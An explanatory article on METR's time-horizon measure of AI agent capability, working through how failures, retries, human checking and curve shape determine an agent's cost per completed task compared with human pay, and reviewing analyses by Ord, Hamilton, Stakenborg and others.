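# What AI agents cost and how long they take, compared with human workers, on tasks at their time horizon

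## What a time horizon measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that uses a computer to do a task. It runs commands, edits files and looks things up until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The model by itself only reads and writes text. Software called a scaffold gives it tools and feeds the results back to it after each step. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are scaffolds built for programming.

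The time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. It rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. An agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours.

Forecasters use the measure when they argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about how fast that would happen, and a steadily rising curve of task lengths looks like evidence on the question. Naam (2026), a critic of the faster forecasts, observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that famous charts predicting a fast takeoff often build on METR's concept and data.

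The calculation of a time horizon doesn't include how much the agent spends or how long it runs. So an agent that can do a job that takes an expert two hours doesn't necessarily save someone two hours' pay.

### From timed humans to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a human nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between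 two formats and writing a script to do it takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. Every task is scored automatically.

To get those human times, METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as quickly as they could. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (multiply the *n* times together and take the *n*th root), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

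Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, a threshold set to represent human performance turns it into pass or fail. For each agent METR fits this curve:

*p* = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting determines the other two numbers, β, which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, so *p* is σ(0), or one half.

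Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They also found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor for o3 is five, its 80% horizon is 22 minutes and β is about 0.86 (using natural logarithms). Because the curve is symmetric in the logarithm of time, o3's predicted success rate is 20% on tasks five times longer than its 50% horizon, or a little over nine hours.

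The time a task takes a human is a decent but imprecise predictor of how difficult it is for an AI. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about 50% of the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from one task to another. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts GPT-5's horizon on the original task suite at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

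The time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

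### Whose hours they are

METR's task lengths are based on the time needed by someone competent but new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own internal programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes, so an agent that costs much less than a contractor might not cost less than a maintainer.

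The task lengths also leave out human failures, since they are based only on the 286 successes among 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the failed attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28 to 47%.

Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with complete instructions and a checkable answer, and they involve no colleagues or clients. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

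Naam's complaint is about this gap between the task suite and the workplace. He compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, he gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark horizons are converted from another index, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. The direction fits METR's own findings that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

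### Human time, running time and spending

The formula for the time horizon does not use the agent's wall-clock time, which is the time that passes from start to finish. On a task that takes a human expert two hours, an agent might finish in twenty minutes or work overnight. METR says the horizon measures how difficult a task is, "rather than the time an AI spends to complete the task", so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans when they succeed, but it does not publish exact times.

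A time horizon also doesn't measure what the agent spends. Models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that average a little less than an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the million tokens, usually more for those the model writes than for those it reads. The inference cost of a task, meaning the cost of running the trained model on it, is mostly the number of tokens multiplied by their prices.

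The amount a model reads can add up quickly, because at every step it rereads the record of what it has done so far, and that record keeps growing. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about ten million tokens in total. Many companies charge less for text the model has recently read, which reduces the cost considerably. Two agents can therefore reach the same answer at very different costs, depending on how many steps they take, how much they write while reasoning, and what their makers charge per token.

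### A budget meant not to bind

METR runs each agent "up to a token and time limit" and afterwards checks whether the model had a sufficient token budget. An agent with very few tokens fails nearly every task because it has to stop too early. Its success rate rises as the budget grows, then levels off when more tokens would not help with the tasks it still fails. A sufficient budget most naturally means one at which the success rate has levelled off.

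A generous limit is sensible for measuring ability, because under a tight one an agent might score poorly only because its allowance was too small. But the headline figure doesn't account for how much of the allowance the agent used. A success that used nearly all of it counts the same as one that used a hundredth.

METR also tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures before the real test begins. Horizons seem fairly insensitive to the details of the scaffold, at least across the one change that METR has documented closely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared two sets of testing software on the enlarged task suite, and o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other. The comparison covers only success, and two scaffolds with equal success rates may still use different numbers of tokens.

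A budget that doesn't limit the models also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. If newer models use more tokens per task than older ones did, some of the growth in horizons reflects heavier spending. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, raises this possibility while trying to explain why progress sped up after 2024. It cites Toby Ord's argument that spending more at run time has driven most of the recent gains, along with a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. According to the essay, the faster pace should soon fade if Ord is right. The horizon figures can't settle the argument because they don't include what each model spent.

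### Where horizons stand

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of the models it could still run. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote in March after joining METR, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
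|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite has almost no tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on just five of those; the other 26 have estimated lengths. With so few hard tasks, small choices in method can change the result. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the suite, though the model was the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake and reports that correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.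 In May 2026, when METR added an early estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. It also reports that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper estimated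 a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

The models did much worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Human costs also become harder to measure as tasks get longer. For a one-hour task, METR usually has completion times from people who did it. The lengths of longer tasks are more often estimates, so the human wage costs calculated from them are estimates too.

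### Same horizon, different bill

Suppose two agents each have a time horizon of two hours, and both complete the same two-hour task. One uses a million tokens at $2 per million, for a total of $2. The other runs on a more expensive model at $10 per million, tries several approaches, checks its work at length and uses 20 million tokens, for a total of $200. A programmer paid $60 an hour would have cost $120. These prices are invented, but they illustrate what a time horizon leaves out. METR's chart would place both agents at the same height, although one costs a sixtieth as much as the programmer and the other costs more than the programmer. The chart therefore doesn't show which of the two real agents resemble when they work on the longest tasks they can manage.

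## The arithmetic of a finished task: failures, retries and checking

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and failed runs cost money too, so a finished task costs more on average than a single run. A programmer's pay should therefore be compared with the agent's cost per success, which is the expected total spending, including failed attempts, for each completed task.

Suppose one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user keeps trying until an attempt works. Call the expected number of attempts *N*. The user always makes the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they are back where they started. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*, and

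cost per success = *c* / *p*

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed this ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* for comparing language models with each other and with human experts. The ratio is infinite for a model that can never do the task.

A programmer who charges $150 an hour would cost $300 for a two-hour task. If an agent with a two-hour horizon attempts the task for $9, it costs 3% as much as the programmer, in line with measurements of successful runs. The agent succeeds half the time, so each success costs $18 on average.

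The $9 has to be an average over all attempts. If successful runs cost $9 but failed runs continue to the token limit and cost $30, each success costs $39, because it comes with one failure on average. A cost ratio based only on successful runs leaves out the cost of the failures.

The human price also depends on an assumption by Erol and colleagues that a qualified expert gets the answer right nearly every time. Only about half of METR's timed human attempts at its longer tasks succeeded, and at that rate the programmer's cost per success would be about $585. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* notes that many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to models, and someone in a regular job would presumably fail less often. Still, $300 is somewhat low, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the agent.

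### Paying someone to check

The $18 excludes the cost of checking whether the agent succeeded. That cost is close to zero for code with a good set of automatic tests. Otherwise a person has to check the work. Checking times on paid work vary, but if a check takes ten minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $25, almost three times as much as the attempt. The user has to check failures as well as successes, so the cost per success is ($9 + $25) / 0.5 = $68.

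The agent is still much cheaper than the programmer, but checking now makes up about three-quarters of its cost. If token prices halved, the cost per success would fall only from $68 to $59.

The cost of checking can also justify spending more on each attempt. When checking is free, doubling the cost of an attempt pays off only if the success rate more than doubles, which is impossible for an agent that already succeeds half the time. With a $25 check, doubling the cost of an attempt from $9 to $18 raises the total from $34 to $43, and the extra spending pays for itself once the success rate rises from 50% to 63%. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting (asking several times and taking the most common answer) and self-refinement (having the model revise its own work) rarely lowered the cost of a correct answer. However, they didn't count the cost of human checking, which might make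 some of these techniques worthwhile.

A ten-minute check can also miss failures. If it misses one in five, the user accepts 60% of attempts and pays only $57 per accepted result, but one accepted result in six is wrong. The $57 excludes the later cost of those mistakes, so careless checking makes an agent look cheaper than it is.

Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that, when no automatic test exists, picking an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model stops giving better results beyond several hundred attempts. METR quotes this finding in a review of ways to measure agents.

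### Trying once before calling a human

Few people would keep retrying forever. A more realistic policy is to let the agent try once and hand the task to a human if it fails. In the example, the expected cost is

$34 + (1 − *p*) × $300

At a 50% success rate this comes to $184. That is more than the $68 from retrying, but the user never pays more than $334. The policy costs less than going straight to the human when *p* × $300 is more than $34, so it breaks even at a success rate of about 11%. If checking were free, it would break even at 3%.

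Retrying until success breaks even at the same 11% success rate, because each attempt costs $34 and saves $300 if it works. If a failure doesn't change the odds of success, retrying is worthwhile whenever the first attempt was.

Erol and colleagues give each problem to whichever is cheaper, a model or an expert. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, the average cost per problem was $15.33 when the only model available was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, presumably because far fewer problems had to go to the expert. The calculation assumes the user knows the model's success rate on each problem beforehand, but a real user with a new task knows, at best, an average for similar tasks.

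### How the cost grows with length

If the cost of an attempt stays at 3% of the human price for tasks of any length, the cost per success depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This assumption probably understates the agent's cost on longer tasks, because the agent rereads a growing record at every step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer: the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is how radioactive atoms decay, and the 50% time horizon *h* becomes a half-life:

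*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord attributes this to long tasks having many steps, any of which can fail the whole task, and to agents being bad at recovering from mistakes. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured a quarter for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close given the noise.

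With a cost ratio of *r* for a single attempt, the cost per success is *r* × 2^(*t*/*h*) times the human price. Agent and human reach cost parity when that equals one, which happens at

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*r*)

At *r* = 3%, a finished task costs the same from the agent as from the human when it is about 5*h* long, or ten hours for the agent in the example. The agent succeeds on 3% of attempts at that length, so a success takes about 33 attempts on average, each costing 3% of what the human would charge. Halving the price of an attempt increases the break-even length by only one *h*.

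METR's logistic curve gives a very different result. Its average slope is about 0.6, measured in natural log-odds of failure per doubling of task length. The units follow from METR's statement that a slope of 0.25 multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28 when task length doubles, since *e*^0.25 is 1.28. A slope of 0.6 therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 1.82 per doubling. Converted to natural logarithms of length, it is a β of 0.87, which fits the measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons.

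METR (2026) also gives a formula for the task length at which an agent succeeds with any chosen probability. Setting that probability to *r* gives the point of parity:

*t* = *h* × (1/*r* − 1)^(1/β)

For *r* = 3% and β = 0.87, parity is at about 55*h*. The agent with a two-hour horizon would be worth retrying on tasks of up to 110 hours, nearly three working weeks. (Anyone who mistook the 0.6 for a slope in natural logarithms would get about 330*h*.)

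Hamilton (2026) suggested a curve that falls between these two. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, adds a shape parameter κ to Ord's model:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is lower, the curve falls more slowly for long tasks, as if an agent that had survived the early part of a task were less likely to fail later. Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's data and found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With this curve, parity is at *h* × (log₂(1/*r*))^(1/κ), or about 10*h* when κ is 0.7.

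Here is the cost per success under each curve for the agent in the example, with free checking:

| Task length | Human price | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $300 | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 hours | $600 | $72 | $56 | $51 |
| 10 hours | $1,500 | $1,440 | $382 | $226 |
| 20 hours | $3,000 | $92,160 | $2,904 | $751 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $189 million | $50,840 | $2,587 |

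### Why the far end of the curve matters

The three curves are hard to tell apart up to twice the horizon, but at twenty times the horizon the largest of their three costs is about 70,000 times the smallest. The region far beyond the horizon matters because attempts are cheap. An attempt that costs 3% of the human price is worth buying until the success rate falls to about 3%, which happens only there.

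The evidence there is poor. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. METR tested several kinds of curve on tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and the logistic predicted the results about equally well. Ord has since accepted that his constant rate is probably wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he says he would slightly favour the Weibull, but that the data aren't enough to choose between it and METR's logistic.

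More runs would help only if the tasks were long enough. As of March 2026, METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so it couldn't show how an agent with a two-hour horizon performs on a 110-hour task. The longer tasks METR added in November should help.

The parity point depends heavily on the fitted slope. With *r* at 3%, parity comes at 20*h* if the slope is 0.8 per doubling, and at over 400*h* if it is 0.4. Failures on very easy tasks can shift the slope. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, the curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on short tasks can therefore change the estimated cost of tasks that last for weeks. Extrapolating to such long tasks is also doubtful because Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single slope doesn't fit even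 the lengths METR has tested.

### Stakenborg's cost wall

In February 2026, Margot Stakenborg used Ord's curve to argue that agents face a cost wall. She modeled an agent with a five-hour horizon that takes 80 steps per hour of human work, at $0.22 per step. An attempt therefore costs $17.60 per hour of human work, or 12% of the cost of a human earning $150 an hour. Human costs rise in proportion to task length while the agent's costs rise exponentially, so the agent eventually costs more than the human. In her model, this happens at around 12 to 16 hours.

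She concluded that cheaper inference wouldn't move the wall much and that only a longer horizon would. The formula supports this. On an eight-hour task, making each step five times cheaper divides the cost per success by five, while raising the horizon from one hour to five divides it by 84.

After Ord pointed her to Hamilton's analysis, Stakenborg revised the model using a κ of 0.7. The crossing moved to around 24 hours. The agent's cost for an 80-hour task fell from about 7,700 times a human's under the constant rate to about 15 times, which would still make an agent a bad choice for the job on these assumptions.

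The revision also added the cost of checking. Stakenborg assumed that a person reviews each attempt for a fifth of the time the task would take a human. That costs $30 per hour of human work, compared with $17.60 for the agent itself. A checked attempt then costs 32% of the human price, and parity moves back to about ten hours. If an agent succeeds less than a fifth of the time, it isn't worth using even if it runs for free, because reviewing its attempts costs more than having a person do the task.

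The next table gives the task length, as a multiple of the horizon, at which retrying reaches parity. The middle row assumes ten minutes of checking for every two hours of task length.

| Cost of one checked attempt, as a share of the human price | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (free checking) | 5.1 | 10.1 | 55 |
| 11% (ten minutes per two hours) | 3.1 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
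| 32% (Stakenborg's assumptions) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

So the dispute about the shape of the curve matters most where checking costs almost nothing, as with software that has good tests. Where a person has to review a lot of the work, parity falls at around twice the horizon on all three curves, and METR can test tasks of that length.

Stakenborg assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months and reach 40 hours in November 2027. Judging by reports of METR's latest results, models got there about a year earlier. With a 40-hour horizon and her original price per step, in her model an agent would do a one-week task for 63% of the human price, including checking.

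### Splitting a task

This steep rise in cost also depends on nobody being able to check the work until the end. Suppose a 20-hour task splits easily into ten two-hour pieces, and someone checks each piece for $25 before the next one starts. Each finished piece costs $68, so the whole task costs $680. Under the constant failure rate, attempting the task in one go would cost $92,160, even with free checking. But METR chooses tasks that don't split so easily, and someone has to plan the pieces and fit them together.

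A small experiment gives some support for splitting tasks at checked points. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through chains of simple arithmetic where each step used the previous answer. The model got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573 of 800. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short chain.

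In Zhao's experiment, the risk at a given step depended on how long the whole task was. This counts somewhat against the idea that a long task is just a series of short ones, each with its own fixed risk, though the models were small and the tasks weren't agent tasks.

Zhao also objects to the usual reading of Hamilton's κ. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is lower for some kinds of task than for others. Successes on long tasks will then come mostly from the kinds with low rates, so the average curve will flatten as though agents became more reliable the longer they worked. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less can arise this way, and METR's average β is 0.87.

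This weakens Stakenborg's argument that dividing a long plan among fresh agents makes failure more likely, because each new agent starts again in the risky early phase. That phase may not exist. The average curve would be the same whether or not it does, and so would any cost that depends only on that curve.

### When the same tasks keep failing

A more serious problem with the retry formula is that it assumes a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded either every time or never on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

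An agent might face six such tasks, each with a human price of $300, and always solve two, never solve two, and solve the other two half the time. It would succeed on half of all first attempts, like the agent in the example. On average, the user would then have three unsolved tasks: the two the agent never solves and one of the two it sometimes solves. A second attempt at these would succeed 17% of the time, and a third attempt at whatever remains would succeed 10% of the time.

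With checked attempts at $34, the break-even success rate is about 11%, so the user should try the agent twice and then give the task to a human. The average cost is $176 per task, compared with $68 from the formula at the same 50% success rate. That still saves a lot of money, but most of the cost is now human pay. Even if attempts and checks were free, the human would have to do a third of the tasks, at a cost of $100 when averaged over all tasks.

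"Always" refers only to the runs METR made, usually six to eight per task. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail six times in a row more often than not. More attempts might therefore solve some of the apparently impossible tasks, but they are worth paying for only if checking is cheap. At a 5% success rate, a success costs $180 with free checking and $680 with the ten-minute check.

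The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. METR's standard fit assumes all runs are independent, which Fithian calls "certainly wrong". According to Zhao, Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This can happen without the runs influencing each other if some tasks suit an agent and others don't. The average success rate is then a poor guide to any particular task.

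This objection doesn't change the break-even point for a first attempt. The user doesn't yet know which kind of task they have, so whether that attempt is worth making depends only on the average success rate. Under METR's logistic curve, with free checking, the agent is therefore still worth trying once on tasks of up to 55*h*. But the saving may be much smaller than the retry formula implies.

That curve gives the agent a 12% success rate on a 20-hour task, which costs $3,000 when a human does it. If every such task has a 12% chance of success on each attempt, retrying until the agent succeeds costs $751 on average, a saving of 75%. If the agent always solves 12% of these tasks and never solves the rest, the best policy is to try once and pay a human if it fails, which costs $2,730 on average, a saving of 9%. Both cases produce the same time horizon and the same curve, so distinguishing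 them requires repeated runs on the same long tasks and a record of what every run cost, including the failures.

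## What successful runs cost, and whether the hourly cost is rising

METR compared agents' costs with human pay in the first version of the paper that introduced the time horizon (Kwa et al., March 2025). It valued a human expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the human would have earned for the same task, or less than $29 for a two-hour task.

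The researchers argued that the agents had untapped ability. The scaffolds used fairly little extra computing at run time, so a developer could spend several times as much on each task, for example by running the agent repeatedly and keeping the best attempt, and still pay less than a human would cost.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the best model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. It also pools successes on tasks of every length, and agents succeed much more often on short tasks, so many of the cheap runs were probably on tasks well within their ability. Forecasters need to know what agents cost on the longest tasks they can manage. If that cost rises as a share of human pay with each new model, the longest tasks will eventually be too expensive to give to agents when they first become able to do them.

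### Ord's lines of constant cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines the worry that the hourly cost of agents is rising. Ord notes that over about seven years, models grew about 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the resulting increase in cost. Agents' ability to compete with humans depends on how fast the cost of a task grows compared with the time horizon. If both triple every year, agents cost the same fraction of human pay as before. If the cost grows faster, that fraction rises and the leading agents become less practical to use.

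Ord therefore asked how agents' hourly cost was changing. He defined it as the cost of completing a task whose length equals the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a human would need for that task. If a human would need two hours and the agent spends $30, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

He asked METR for its spending data, but METR explained that he couldn't answer the question from its totals. METR deliberately sets generous budgets, so the total may be barely enough to reach a model's full horizon or many times the amount needed.

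Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots each model's horizon against the maximum cost allowed per task. METR ran each model with one fixed token budget, then calculated its horizon at every smaller budget by counting runs that hadn't finished within that budget as failures. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for humans is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten as the allowed cost increases.

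Ord first drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. If the budget is *C*, the horizon is *h* and the hourly cost is *r*, then *r* = *C*/*h*, so

log *h* = log *C* − log *r*

Each hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper ones lie further to the left. For every model, Ord found the line that just grazes its curve. He called the point of contact the sweet spot, and it gives the model's lowest hourly cost. Below that budget, spending 10% more extends the horizon by more than 10%. Above it, the same increase extends the horizon by less. (Ord equates the sweet spot with the point of inflection on ordinary axes, which is slightly wrong. It is where the average return per dollar peaks, and by then the return on the next dollar is already falling.)

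Ord also marked where each curve's plateau starts, because some curves extend much further into the flat part than others. He defined this "saturation point" as the point where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by about 1%, and doubling the budget extends it by about 7%. He acknowledged that a tenth was an arbitrary choice.

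The last column of this table multiplies his hourly costs by the horizon to get the budget for one task.

| Model and point on its curve | Hourly cost | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (from xAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5, 45-minute horizon | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, two-hour horizon | $120 | $240 |
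| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | |

On these figures, reaching a two-hour horizon with GPT-5 costs about 25 times as much as reaching a 45-minute one. At two hours, GPT-5 costs as much as the human. At its full horizon, o3 costs nearly three times as much as the human and still fails half the time.

When Ord compared the models, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some were already close to human pay. If so, METR's trend partly reflects growth in spending that can't continue, and the practical use of agents will fall further behind that trend.

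### Ord's own doubts

Ord advised against relying heavily on the chart's finding that OpenAI's reasoning models cost as much as humans. METR had only estimated the prices of these models, using the costs of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models seemed so much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI, and he suspected that their true costs were several times lower.

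He also had data on only a few models, and he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated any trend lines. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the limits of the data, he replied that it was enough to raise the question and illustrate what an answer might look like, "but not to really answer it".

Some of the curves also jump upward at the end, and Ord had no good way to handle this. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, METR explains that the software reminds a model to submit its answer when it is about to run out of tokens. A model might have solved a task much earlier but kept working until the reminder. Its success would then appear on the chart at close to the full budget, making the model look more expensive than it needs to be.

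Using the early part of a long run to estimate what an agent would do on a small budget causes a similar problem. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR points out that people and agents may work differently if they know how much they can spend. An agent given only $5 might take a more direct route than an agent spending the first $5 of a $500 budget. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

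The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report contains a similar chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, so it doesn't depend on estimated prices. Ord found that models with longer horizons still used more tokens, but that OpenAI's reasoning models were closer to the others, which supports his suspicion about their prices. However, METR warns that comparing token use can be misleading when scaffolds and interfaces differ. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action because the scaffold couldn't request several replies at once through the model's interface. METR gave it 32 million tokens per attempt, more than any earlier model, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

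### Larger tasks or a larger share

An agent's bill can rise because the agent is doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or because it is using more computing for tasks of the same size. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to separate these two causes. If an agent's bill rises from $2 to $20 because it has moved from tasks worth $100 of human pay to tasks worth $1,000, the cost ratio stays at 2%.

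According to the essay, an agent's costs should grow roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, as a human's do. Past that point, doubling the horizon might take about eight times as much computing. A better model extends the range where costs stay proportional, so it can do longer tasks at the same fraction of human pay. The essay illustrates this with made-up curves, and its claim that most of the progress in 2025 looked like this is only a suspicion. The essay mentions possible exceptions, such as the advances that led to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

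One reader objected that agents' costs may stay proportional to human costs over a shorter range of task lengths for ordinary jobs than for benchmark tasks. A senior engineer spends much of a four-hour job working out what needs to be done, helped by knowledge of the code and its users. An agent without that knowledge would try more wrong approaches, and its costs could grow faster than the human's on larger jobs.

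### Costs run by run

A 2026 reanalysis posted on LessWrong tested the idea on METR's public run data. It estimated each run's cost from the number of tokens used and divided that by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. This gives a cost ratio for every run without inferring anything from a budget cap.

To find costs near the limit of each model's ability, the reanalysis used only tasks that the model had completed and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon (roughly 95 to 155 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon). It then took the median cost ratio.

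Successful runs by current leading models cost about 3% of what human workers would cost for the same tasks. This ratio did not trend upward across successive models, even though their time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Results were similar for narrower and wider ranges of task length. The ratio also stayed well below one at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, although o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive there.

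Including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. The median barely changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

The reanalysis also found that, among tasks completed by the same model, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. It should have risen if a few very expensive successes on long tasks had been pushing horizons up. The suggested explanation is that agents complete few long tasks, and probably complete the ones that happen to be cheap for them.

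Another possible reason is that agents' spending is only loosely related to how long a task takes a human. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. The rank correlation between the tokens used and experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer was only 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. If token use rises more slowly than human time, the cost ratio falls on longer tasks even without selection.

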